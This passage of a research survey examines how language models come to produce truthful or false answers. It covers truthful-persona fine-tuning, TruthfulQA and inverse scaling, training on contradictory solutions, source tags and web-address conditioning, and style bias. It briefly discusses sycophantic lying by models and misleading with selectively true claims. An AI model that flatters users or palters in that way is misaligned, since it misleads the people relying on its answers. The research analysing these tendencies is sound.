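Fine-tuning a model on truthful answers nearly doubled the share of its answers that were truthful, and fine-tuning it on untruthful answers reduced that share almost to zero. The gain remained when Joshi and colleagues excluded a category of questions, such as conspiracies or superstitions, from training. Training on a quarter of the questions produced the same gain as training on all of them. The model couldn't have learned the test answers from this training, so it must have learned something more general. Joshi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moved it toward a truthful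 persona it already had.

The model may simply have learned to distrust the premise of a question. The researchers themselves note that many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false presupposition and that "no" is often the right answer. A model that learns this distrust will do well on the other questions too, even if it has no concept of a truthful speaker.

The controls fit this explanation rather well. Fine-tuning on the correct answers in TriviaQA lowered the score from 39% to 24%, when on the persona account it should have made little difference. But trivia questions nearly always have a sound premise and a definite answer, so a model trained on them might well learn to go along with whatever a question assumes. This is a guess, since nobody tried to separate the two accounts by training on truthful answers to questions that all have sound premises.

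On BIG-bench, which was meant as a check on such shortcuts, truthful fine-tuning raised the score by about 5 percentage points. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Untruthful fine-tuning lowered the score by 23 points, which is too much to be noise. The experiment therefore gives better evidence for a general tendency toward falsehood than toward truth. One reason may be that a model needs the relevant facts to answer truthfully but not to answer falsely.

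Alpaca is also weak evidence about pretraining, because it had learned to answer questions from an OpenAI model's example answers before these tests, and a truthful persona could have come from those answers. Even so, the idea has since spread to finished chatbots. Anthropic's *persona selection model* treats the assistant as a character that a pretrained model can already play and that post-training refines.

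### Truthful and untruthful arithmetic

To connect truthfulness to the training data, Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on equations by invented authors, which they call agents. Each line is a token naming the agent, followed by an equation. Every operator has two possible meanings, and the experimenters picked one at random to be the true meaning. A truthful agent uses the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and an untruthful agent uses it at most 20% of the time.

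They varied whether agents that were truthful on one operator were also truthful on the others. In the version with a truthful cluster, agents A and B were truthful on all four operators and C was truthful on none. In the other version, A, B and C were each truthful on two operators, in different combinations. Agents D to G were the same in both versions and never used the fourth operator in training.

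| Agent | With a truthful cluster | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| A | true, true, true, true | true, true, false, false |
| B | true, true, true, true | false, false, true, true |
| C | false, false, false, false | false, true, false, true |
| D | false, false, false, ? | false, false, false, ? |
| G | true, true, true, ? | true, true, true, ? |

When the data contained the cluster, the model predicted that G would use the true meaning of the fourth operator and that D would use the false one. Without the cluster, the data still included true equations for every operator, but the model's predictions followed no clear pattern. It predicted false answers from G, the most truthful agent. G's record most resembled A's, and A was untruthful on the fourth operator. In a related experiment with more operators, having a cluster in the data made linear probes better at predicting whether the model's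 answer would be true.

So a large amount of true text isn't enough for a model to generalize truthfulness. The same speakers also have to be truthful across topics, in a way the model can recognize. The same would apply to strategic assertion. If mattress sellers write much like vitamin sellers, and both leave out their products' drawbacks, a model could expect omissions from a mattress seller who starts selling vitamins.

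The experiment makes the inference much easier than the web does, though. A token identifies the speaker exactly, whereas even human readers often disagree about whether a web page is selling something. The true and false answers are equally hard to compute, which probably isn't the case for most real facts and myths. The experimenters also chose the true meanings at random, so truth has no special role. The model learned that agents who agree on three operators tend to agree on a fourth, and it would have learned any other consistent habit the same way.

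Joshi and colleagues also studied how the small model arrives at an answer by training two probes on its activations just before the true and false answers diverge. One probe predicted the true answer and the other predicted the false one. They were right 93% and 96% of the time for D, the least truthful agent, and 100% and 79% of the time for G. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation were right about 46% and 24% of the time.

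The network therefore seems to compute both answers and then output the one that fits the agent. If large models work like this, a model that writes a slanted answer for a supplement shop may also represent the accurate answer, and fine-tuning for truthfulness would only have to change which one it outputs. But this evidence comes from a four-layer network doing arithmetic, and Joshi and colleagues left larger models for later work. A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use.

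### When style gives nothing away

Joshi and colleagues don't settle which features a model uses to recognize a truthful persona. If the main one is formal prose, the model would mistake a well-written falsehood for the truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed that a model can learn to distinguish true statements from false ones without relying on style, as long as true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also claim that the Earth is flat.

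They trained one-layer transformers on pairs of facts, such as a country with its capital and a person with a nationality. In each training example, either both facts were correct or both answers were random, and nothing in the wording gave away which. When the range of possible answers is large, a model that tracks this hidden truth value lowers its loss on the second fact by

H(ρ) = −ρ · log ρ − (1 − ρ) · log(1 − ρ)

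where ρ is the share of truthful examples. The benefit peaks at 0.69 when half the examples are truthful. In the main experiment 99% were, which leaves a benefit of only 0.056, but the models still learned to separate true from false. They memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches of training, and the truth signal appeared suddenly after about 7,500.

Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in Llama 3 8B when they had it complete sentences about which language a person speaks. The probability of the correct word was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences of the same kind than after two true ones. Shifting the model's activations in the direction that separates true from false statements partly reversed this drop. In the mixture's terms, a false statement is a cue about the speaker even when it is written in the same flat style as a true one.

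Their evidence that real text has this structure is weaker. They used news articles in which annotators had labeled each event, and events labeled "certainly false" appeared together about twice as often as expected by chance. But that label marks events the article presents as not having happened, so an accurate report that a dam did not burst would contain a "certainly false" event. The clustering of negated events in news is therefore weak evidence about whether falsehoods cluster on the web, although they probably do.

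Models also probably don't learn a single signal for truth. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that probes for truth transfer well between most domains, including definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but fail on sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. This exception matters here because saying what pleases the audience is a large part of strategic assertion. A model could accurately represent which statements are true and use a different mechanism for flattery.

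The signal also doesn't always track truth. Wen and colleagues prompted OLMo 3 with examples of claims that were obviously true or obviously false, then asked it about surprising ones, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Over the course of pretraining, the model repeatedly switched between judging claims by whether they were true and by whether they sounded true. A persona built on what sounds true would be easily misled by confident writing.

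### What cooperative writers leave in the text

Speakers' habits also affect which sentences appear together. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, used this to show that the norms of conversation leave information about meaning in plain text. They start from the same kind of mixture, with belief states in place of speaker types:

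P(z) = Σ_w P(w) · P(z | w)

Here w is what a writer believes about the world, and z is a text. A Viking hero is far more likely to say "We swung our swords" than someone reviewing a coffee maker is, but a model is trained only on the mixture of text from different writers.

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. Merrill and colleagues begin with writers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. For such writers, x entails y exactly when P(xy) = P(xx), that is, when a writer who has just written x is as likely to write y next as to repeat x.

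Suppose John has one, two or three cats with equal probability, and the only possible sentences are that he has at least one, at least two or at least three. Writers who believe he has two cats can choose between two true sentences, and those who believe he has three can choose among all three. The probability of "at least two" followed by "at least one" is ⅓ × (¼ + ⅑), or about 0.12. The probability of "at least two" twice is the same, so "at least two" entails "at least one". The probability of "at least one" followed by "at least two" is also 0.12, but the probability of "at least one" twice is 0.45, because writers who believe he has one cat can write that too. These probabilities differ, so "at least one" does not entail "at least two".

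Real writers don't pick truths at random. Merrill and colleagues therefore prove a second result for writers who follow Grice, in the sense that they try to inform the reader without going on too long, and never repeat what the reader has already learned. With $ for the end of a text, x entails y when

P(xy) / P(x$) = P(yy) / P(y$)

or, roughly, when y is as redundant after x as it would be after itself. They later added an erratum, because the equation can also hold for two sentences that nearly contradict each other.

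Merrill and colleagues' truthful writers only have to believe what they write, so a sincere believer in a myth satisfies the assumption, but someone who misleads by choosing which true things to say does not. For example, a dairy may print that its yogurt is 90% fat-free but is unlikely to add that it is 10% fat, even though the first statement entails the second. The simpler test would miss this entailment in a corpus written only by dairies. They also prove that some test must exist whenever differences in meaning show up in the probabilities of texts, but the proof doesn't give the formula.

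Counting sentences in a corpus is impractical because, by their estimate, the test needs about 10 billion training sentences to work for four-word sentences, roughly what GPT-3 had, and 10 million times as many for ten-word sentences. A model would have to generalize from the sentences it has seen. Their own experiments used an artificial language with seven utterances, and they doubted that the language models of the time could handle natural text.

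Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, then tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to the largest Llama 2. It detected entailment well above chance on standard datasets, but in the wrong direction. The theory predicts that writers avoid stating what already follows, yet the models gave entailed sentences *higher* scores than other sentences. On those datasets, the reversal was stronger in models that predicted text better. When entailment depended on "and" or "or", the results mostly matched the original theory.

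The explanation seems to be that people repeat themselves when they write. Merrill and colleagues searched several collections of text for sentences that follow logically from the five before them. These made up 0.24% of the sentences they sampled from Wikipedia, 0.5% from Yelp reviews and 1.9% from a collection of news articles. If writers never repeated themselves, the figure would be at most about 0.001%. One reviewer, after complaining that a beer came with a lemon in it, added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Of the examples the researchers examined, 44% were plain repetition and 36% were summaries or conclusions.

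Merrill and colleagues couldn't explain the reversal by allowing for readers who sometimes miss a sentence. Writers' habit of building up to a conclusion might explain it, but the researchers only sketched that account and couldn't rule out systematic errors in the models' probabilities. Either way, the models had learned a good deal about which statements follow from which, and about people's habit of repeating themselves. They would presumably learn the dairy's silence about fat in the same way.

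## Which falsehoods a model copies and which it discards

Models copy popular falsehoods from the web more readily than scattered errors. Many people have written that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck, so training a model to predict text encourages it to reproduce the claim. Other errors, such as a mistyped date or a botched sum, appear only once. Recent experiments suggest that frequency is not the only reason for the difference.

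### TruthfulQA and imitative falsehoods

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, distinguished two reasons a model might give a false answer. It may have learned its training text badly, as when GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). Or the training text may make the false answer likely. They called this second kind of false answer an imitative falsehood. A larger model should make fewer multiplication mistakes but produce more imitative falsehoods, because it predicts its training text better.

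TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat human misconceptions, using 817 short questions that some people would answer wrongly because of them. Of these, 437 are left from a first batch that was tried on the largest version of GPT-3, after removing the questions it consistently got right. The other 380 were written with that experience in mind but not tested first. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "no comment" always passes. TruthfulQA therefore also records whether each answer is informative.

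The best result came from the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It answered 58% of the questions truthfully, while a person with internet access answered 94% truthfully. But only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. Changing the prompt greatly affected how many answers were true but had little effect on how many were both true and informative, so the encouraging prompt seems to have made the model more evasive rather than more accurate.

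Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", and the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Part of the decline with size is therefore due to small models giving answers with too little content to be wrong.

Lin and colleagues chose the questions partly from GPT-3's own failures, so the wording might have caused the models' errors. To check this, they changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these versions. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference, and the trend on the original questions also appeared in a model family that they hadn't used to select them. The models were most likely imitating their training text, although the evidence comes from their answers, not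 from counts of how often that text repeats each myth.

The results also depend on how the models produced their answers. Lin and colleagues had them always output the most probable next token. A model that gives a myth a probability of 70% will then state it nearly every time, so even a well-calibrated model can appear certain that the myth is true.

### The reversal at larger scale

Lin and colleagues thought making GPT-3 five times larger was unlikely to help much. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find other tasks on which larger models do worse. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won prizes, and McKenzie and colleagues attributed only one of the 11 to imitation of undesirable patterns in the training data. In that task, a model has to conclude from "if P then Q" and "not Q" that P is false, an inference that people often get wrong.

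Wei, Kim and colleagues then ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM (*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, 2022). The largest version of PaLM had about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Larger versions kept doing worse on only four tasks. On six others, performance fell and then recovered as model size increased. On the logic task, for example, accuracy was 100% at 1 billion parameters, 0% at 8 billion, 58% at 62 billion and 76% at 540 billion. Wei and colleagues cite TruthfulQA as an earlier example of the same U shape.

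They suggest that medium-sized models are capable enough to do an easier "distractor" task, such as giving the answer people usually give, and that only larger models can ignore it. They didn't test this, and it doesn't explain why larger models would ignore the usual answer. If a myth is the most likely continuation, giving it a high probability lowers the training loss at every size. Larger models may make better use of context. A web page that asks "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" is often about to explain that it doesn't, and a model that recognizes such pages will predict the correction. This explanation is a guess, but it would fit the conditional hypothesis.

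In January 2025, *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* reported that larger models seemed to do better on the benchmark even without post-training, though it was less certain that this held for open-ended answers. Base models still scored far below chatbots of similar general ability.

In *Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025), human raters judged only 36% of the English answers from the base version of Llama 3 70B, a capable model from 2024, to be truthful. The figure for the post-trained version was 67%. The base model appeared more truthful in Spanish, at 58%, but it often declined to answer in that language. Only 67% of its Spanish answers were informative, compared with 98% of its English ones.

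### What the benchmark can still show

The leading assistants now get nearly perfect scores on the benchmark in English. In *KatotohananQA*, Nery, Catignas and Tiam-Lee (2025) gave seven of them a version with one true and one false answer per question and told them to answer truthfully and scientifically. GPT-5 scored 97.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 97.9%. On a Filipino translation, GPT-5's score didn't change, but DeepSeek V3's fell from 85% to 57%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A model that rejects a myth in English therefore won't necessarily reject it in another language, though some of the drop may come from weaker comprehension of Filipino.

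The seven assistants averaged 98% in English on TruthfulQA's advertising category. This offers only limited reassurance, because the benchmark, like MASK, doesn't measure paltering, which is misleading people with true statements.

The two-answer format replaced a seriously flawed multiple-choice format. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the old version without seeing the questions, using tricks such as choosing the answer least like the others. The benchmark's creators found that nearly all models scored higher on the new format and concluded that the old scores probably didn't depend on such tricks. That is weak evidence, because random guessing also scores higher with two options than with five or six.

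The new format has shortcuts too. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a small model on the pairs of answers alone, and it picked the right one 83% of the time. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reached 68.9% accuracy using only six features of the wording, such as length and hedging. Of the six, the number of negations mattered most.

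Namjoo and colleagues also trained classifiers on several models' internal representations of TruthfulQA's answers, and tested these classifiers on new pairs in which the false answer, rather than the true one, had the negations, hedging and extra length. The classifier based on Llama 3.2 3B picked the true answer only 27% of the time, far below chance. Training it on a cleaned set of 476 pairs raised this to 45%. These results add to the doubt about whether Joshi and colleagues' fine-tuning brought out a truthful persona in Alpaca or just a tendency to say "no".

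None of this proves that leading models use the shortcuts. But even a flawless version of TruthfulQA couldn't show why models copy one falsehood and not another, because nobody knows how often the training text repeats each one. Finding out why requires experiments in which researchers control the corpus.

### Training on contradictory solutions

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on text that contradicts itself. The main corpus contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears twice in the same format, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, and nothing in the problem indicates which will follow.

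In one version of the corpus, the errors are random. The expression 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15, but a faulty last step might give 2x + 11. In the other version, the errors in each type of problem follow a single false rule. If the rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, every expansion is wrong in the same way, and the expression above becomes 2x + 5.

Pair accuracy, the usual test of what a model has learned, is the share of problems on which the model rates the correct solution as more likely than one wrong solution. This measure is biased toward the correct solution whenever an error can take several forms. Suppose a problem has 12 possible wrong answers, the average in this corpus, and the model can't predict which one will appear. If it only reproduces the frequencies in its training data, it gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer about 4%. It then rates the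 correct answer as more likely in every comparison, even though the wrong answers together have the same probability as the correct one.

Krestnikov's alternative, the aggregate share, compares the correct answer with all the wrong ones together:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ)]

The sum includes every wrong answer the error-generating program could have produced. In the example, the 12 wrong answers again add up to 50%, so the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5), or 50%, regardless of how many errors are possible. Because each problem appears exactly once with each kind of solution, a model that matches the frequencies and has no preference scores exactly 50%. Krestnikov calls this score the null.

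| Parameters | Random errors: pair accuracy | Random errors: aggregate share | Consistent rule: aggregate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the model favors correct answers over random errors by only 9 points above the null, or by 37 points when measured by pair accuracy. It has no preference for the truth over a consistent false rule. The share is slightly below 50% because the false answers are a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Where the lengths match, it is 49.3%.

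Small models also put probability on answers that never appeared in training, so the smaller models' very low shares don't mean that they prefer random errors. When Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus with no false rule, the correct answer's share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million. The smaller models could therefore have a weak preference for correct answers that their shares don't show. In a second corpus, built differently, this preference appeared from 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

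Random errors remain at a disadvantage even when they outnumber correct solutions. With four different wrong solutions for every correct one, the correct answer's share was 36.1% at 86 million parameters, against a null of 20%. Errors that consistently follow a single false rule can win out when they are the majority. When they made up 60% of solutions, 3.5-million-parameter models ranked the false answer higher in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they did so in 90%. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because the rule allows only one wrong answer.

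Popular myths look much more like the consistent rule. People who repeat the superstition about breaking a mirror all say it brings seven years of bad luck. TruthfulQA therefore mostly tests the falsehoods this kind of training does least to remove.

Krestnikov also tested ordinary prose by swapping names in Wikipedia paragraphs. When every "France" was changed to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo" in half the paragraphs, the models ranked the true version higher only 46% to 49% of the time. The results of a version with random swaps couldn't be interpreted because there were too many possible false paragraphs to add up. The evidence that models partly discard random errors therefore comes only from mathematics.

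### Predictability and compression

The paper's title refers to an explanation that Krestnikov has mostly given up. Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it, and a consistent false rule takes little memory because the model has to learn it only once, whereas each random error has to be stored separately. A model under pressure to compress might therefore keep the rule and discard the random errors. If so, the more memory a false system takes to store, the more probability the model should shift from it to the truth.

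Two experiments failed to show this. In one, the corpus drew each error at random from a set of up to ten false rules. As the number of rules rose from one to ten, pair accuracy climbed from 47% to 90%, but the aggregate share fell from 48% to 39%. In the other, a single false rule used a table of between 1 and 64 constants. At 86 million parameters, as the table grew, the correct answer's share rose from 56% to 72% when compared with only the wrong answer in the corpus, while the aggregate share went from 56% to 51%. In both cases the apparent effect came from splitting probability among more wrong answers. Krestnikov withdrew the claim, made in the paper's first version, to have found the mechanism, and now treats compression as a motivation for the work.

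The table experiment also produced an exception to the main result, so consistency evidently doesn't always protect a false rule. With only one constant in the table, the false rule is as consistent as the others, yet the correct answer held 55.6% against it at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. This rule changes only the first multiplication in a problem and leaves the rest of the working correct. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why models disfavor it.

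The most informative experiment, which Krestnikov calls the learnable-selector control, keeps the list of possible errors fixed, at about 17 or 18 per problem, and varies only how the wrong answer in the corpus is chosen. In one condition the choice is random. In another, the last digit of one number in the problem determines which of ten fixed amounts is added to the correct product, so a model can learn to predict the error. Other conditions use the sum of two or three last digits, which is harder to learn, or a formula over all the numbers in the problem, which no model learned. The table gives results for 474-million-parameter models on problems that weren't in their training data.

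| What selects the wrong answer | Aggregate share |
|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9% |
| A formula over all the numbers | 54.8% |
| Three last digits | 48.8% |
| Two last digits | 49.2% |
| One last digit | 43.4% |

Making the error predictable moved the correct answer from about 5 points above the null to about 7 below. The contrast between the chance and one-last-digit conditions held at all five model sizes tested, from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The formula's errors are as rule-governed as the others, so its result suggests that the effect depends on whether the model can learn the rule, not on whether a rule exists.

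Despite the 43.4% figure, the correct answer was still more likely than the wrong answer that the false rule selects, with 65% in a direct comparison between the two. Together, these averages imply that the correct answer has roughly 43% of the probability, the selected error 24% and all other errors 33%. The models had apparently learned that an error of this type was likely without fully learning which one. Krestnikov adds that the models may simply have been less sure of the correct answer, because the corpora being compared contained different problems.

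The largest of these models are also tiny by current standards, and in most conditions Krestnikov trained only two models at each size above a billion parameters. These larger models use a newer architecture than the 86-million-parameter ones. A 413-million-parameter model with the older design gave the correct answer only 51.2% of the time against random errors in the same test, so the size of the effect may depend on the architecture.

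### Is commercial spin a learnable rule?

Nobody has run this experiment on advertising, so applying its results to commercial text is an inference. A wrong price on a shop's website may well be a random error, but spin isn't random. A page that sells a mattress praises that mattress and leaves out that the foam sags. A model can predict the praise from the product on sale, much as Krestnikov's models could predict the error from the last digit, and this pattern is probably easier to learn than modular arithmetic. If the analogy holds, a model won't discard spin as noise.

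The effect of sellers' claims on the model's answer to a plain question would then depend on whether the sellers agree. Suppose half the pages about the best mattress come from independent testers, who all recommend the same one, and half from 20 sellers, who each recommend their own. A model that matches these frequencies gives the testers' choice 50% and each seller's 2.5%. The sellers' claims are scattered like random errors, so the model's most likely answer is the testers' choice.

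But suppose all 20 sellers also say that people should replace a mattress every five years, while the testers say ten. Now the sellers' answer has the full 50%, and a few more sales pages would make it the most likely one. On this reasoning, models should be more likely to repeat what a whole industry says than what any one company says about itself. An experimenter could test this by comparing the two kinds of claim at equal frequency.

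The analogy has two weak points. Krestnikov's problems contain no hint of whether a correct or a false solution will follow, but a web page usually carries some sign of who wrote it, and a model could use that sign in the way the conditional hypothesis describes. The aggregate share also compares complete answers that contradict each other. A sales page that never mentions sagging foam doesn't contradict a review that does, and no list of wrong answers would include the omission.

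## How models learn which sources to believe

A signal of who wrote a page, such as a web address, a tag or a style, can change what a model writes next. During training, it can also change how much of the page's content the model absorbs and later repeats even when no source is indicated. Suppose shops recommend buying a new mattress every five years. A model that has learned only that shops say this will write it on a shop's page, but a model that has learned it as a fact about mattresses will also say it when someone simply asks how often to replace one.

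### Tags that mark a reliable source

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) isolated the effect of training by inventing sources that had no reputation. The researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases, such as "xyz", and fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model pretrained on the Pile, on text that used them. The fine-tuning data contained definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", in which "qwerty" is a random tag that stands for a source. It also contained questions and answers that used only the alias, such as a question about what xyz did with the answer "Queen".

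Definitions with one tag always matched the answers, while those with the other tag never did. For example, a definition with the second tag might identify "abc" as Socrates when, according to the answers, abc lived in the UK. In a second stage, the researchers trained the model only on definitions of new aliases, using both tags and no questions. These definitions were all correct, whichever tag they had.

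The model then answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, each with fresh tags and aliases. The training loss was practically the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to predict them equally well, but it made less use of the ones from the unreliable source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learns.

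They have a partial explanation. One small training step on a definition d changes the loss on a question q by about

ΔL(q) ≈ −η · ∇L(d) · ∇L(q)

where η is the step size and ∇L is the gradient, the direction in the space of parameters in which the loss rises fastest. If the two gradients point the same way, learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, it does nothing for the answer. After the first stage, and before any training on the new definitions, the gradients of definitions and their questions were better aligned under the reliable tag. Why training produces this alignment is unclear.

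A model might instead store a claim's source and use it to discount the claim when answering. Linear probes found little evidence of this. They couldn't recover the tag on an alias's definition from the model's activations on a question, although they could when the definitions put the alias before the tag. A failed probe is weak evidence, but if large models work the same way, they would discount a seller's claim during training without storing its source, so they couldn't use the source to reassess the claim later.

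The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and grew with model size, partly because the task requires knowing facts such as where Socrates lived. A tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles also showed the effect, but weakly.

When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model unexpectedly did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues can't explain this, and the order reversed when they trained on all the data at once instead of in two stages. Even if the first stage mainly taught the model to discount the unreliable tag, that wouldn't explain the result, because the model should then have done equally well with the new and reliable tags.

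They also tried tags that didn't perfectly predict whether a definition was true. When half the definitions under each tag were true, the model ignored the tags. When 95% were true under one tag and 5% under the other, the model absorbed false definitions from the mostly accurate source more than true definitions from the mostly inaccurate one. This matters for strategic assertion, because a publisher that is accurate about nearly everything would then have more influence than less accurate publishers, even on the few topics where it misleads.

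These results all come from toy data, and "reliable" here only means that a source's statements help predict the rest of the training text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that models could come to treat conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings as reliable in the same way if enough text appears to support them.

### Useful text among junk

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a much larger effect in small models trained from scratch. They measured how many bits of knowledge about invented people a model stored per parameter. One eighth of the training text was biographies whose facts each appeared 100 times. The other seven eighths was junk biographies drawn from 100 million other people, each of whom appeared so rarely that the model learned almost nothing about them.

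The junk reduced the useful knowledge the model stored by a factor of up to 20. More training helped, but even after each useful fact had appeared 1,000 times, the model stored less than it did after 100 appearances without junk.

Allen-Zhu and Li then put the same special token at the start of every useful biography. This cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and when each fact appeared 300 times, the loss disappeared. They did not tell the model what the token meant. They compare the token to a domain name and suggest that developers put "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph.

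However, the junk in this experiment is as accurate as the useful text, and its facts are too rare to learn, like the serial numbers of products on web pages. Junk that repeatedly stated the same facts about 1,000 people did no harm. Advertising claims are closer to those repeated facts than to serial numbers, so favoring domains with learnable facts would not particularly lead a model to skip a shop's website.

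### Web addresses before documents

Developers had labeled training text before this. *CTRL* (2019) put codes for the source in front of each document, so that users could later ask for text of that kind. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues labeled text with scores from a reward model, a program that predicts how much people will like a text. A user could then put a high score in the prompt to get text that people prefer. Developers could presumably add a score for honesty too, if a trustworthy one existed.

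Tianyu Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used web addresses, which most web corpora already record. For the first 90% of pretraining, they put each document's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text, and trained the model to predict only the text. For the last 10%, which they call the cooldown, they left out the domain names. Without a cooldown, the model did badly on any prompt that lacked one.

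A model of 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks. Ordinary pretraining reached 55.7% on the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. On TruthfulQA, one of the ten benchmarks, the score rose from 35.2% to 38.5%, but that gain is about the size of the margin of error for a test of 817 questions. Ordinary pretraining on 240 billion tokens scored 37.8%.

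Replacing every address with a random string worked just as well. So the training data needs to show which documents come from the same source, but the source's name doesn't have to be meaningful. This fits the experiments with random tags, in which the model also had to learn a source's reliability from its record.

Putting a web address in the prompt can also steer the finished model. Gao and colleagues made up a suitable address for each benchmark, such as factquizmaster.com for a set of science questions, and put it before the prompts. This raised the average score by only 0.5 points, and by 0.1 points in the model trained without addresses. In their introduction, they attribute a gain of 6 points on common-sense questions to factquizmaster.com, but their detailed results list this gain under factmonster.com, a real trivia site. Accuracy rose from 54.7% to 60.9% with that address and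 fell to 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts.

Gao and colleagues had the model write freely after the address en.wikipedia.org and used an automatic classifier to score the text for toxicity. The scores were several times lower than those of an ordinary model writing without an address. The address also made the ordinary model less toxic, presumably because web pages mention Wikipedia often enough for any model to learn what usually follows. The test did not measure whether the text was more accurate, and polite text can still be insincere.

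Later experiments have made the benefits look less certain. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They compared three kinds of label: a page's full web address, a score for its educational quality, and its topic and format, using categories devised by Wettig and colleagues. The table shows average accuracy on nine benchmarks, with no label in the prompt.

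| Label during pretraining | No worked examples in the prompt | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Web address | 46.9% | 47.8% |
| Quality score | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Topic and format | 46.3% | 46.7% |
| Address and quality score | 45.8% | 46.1% |
| Address, then cooldown | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Web addresses helped only when the prompt was long. Adding a quality score removed the benefit, and the recipe with a cooldown did no better than ordinary training. Fan and colleagues suggest that the failure to reproduce the earlier result could be due to differences in the data, models or testing software.

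The format label is the nearest thing here to telling a model "this is a product page". It didn't help the models to learn, but it did help to steer what they wrote. With a suitable topic and format in the prompt, the five-example score of the model trained on those labels rose from 46.7% to 47.5%. Fan and colleagues also exaggerated a label's influence by adjusting the scores, or logits, that the model gives each possible next token:

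adjusted = ℓ(no label) + γ · [ℓ(label) − ℓ(no label)]

When γ is 0, the label has no effect, and when γ is 1, it has its normal effect. Above 1, the model exaggerates the typical features of the kind of page the label names. An experimenter could use this to find out how a model's answers about a product differ when the label names a product page rather than an encyclopedia.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why long prompts matter. The researchers invented 32 related grammars and trained small models on sentences from all of them. For some models, half the training sentences came with labels showing which rules had produced them. The researchers then gave each model the start of an unlabeled sentence to complete.

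Given the first five tokens, a model trained without labels wrote a grammatical sentence 81% of the time, while a model trained with full labels never did. Given 25 tokens, the two were about equal, at 82% and 83%, and a model trained with partial labels reached 88%. Linear probes suggest that the fully labeled model failed at first because, after five tokens, its activations carried almost no information about which grammar was in use. After 50 to 100 tokens, they carried nearly as much as those of the model trained without labels.

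A model that often sees source labels in training has less need to learn P(s | x), the inference from text to speaker in the weighted mixture of speakers. It learns well what each source would write but needs more text to recognize a source. A bare question such as "Does vitamin C prevent colds?" gives it very little text to use. Labeling the web by source might therefore make a model worse at inferring whether a seller or a doctor would answer the question, unless the user also adds a label. No one has tested this on real text.

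### Whether polish passes for reliability

Most web text reaches a model without its URL, so the model has to judge a source by its style. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested which styles a model learns from when sources conflict. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two contradictory sets of facts, such as birth date, university and employer. For each person, five biographies in one style stated one version, and five in another style stated the other. After fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on all the biographies, they used short, plain test sentences to check which version the model gave a higher probability. A score of 50% means no preference.

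| Comparison | Share of facts on which the first style won |
|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% |
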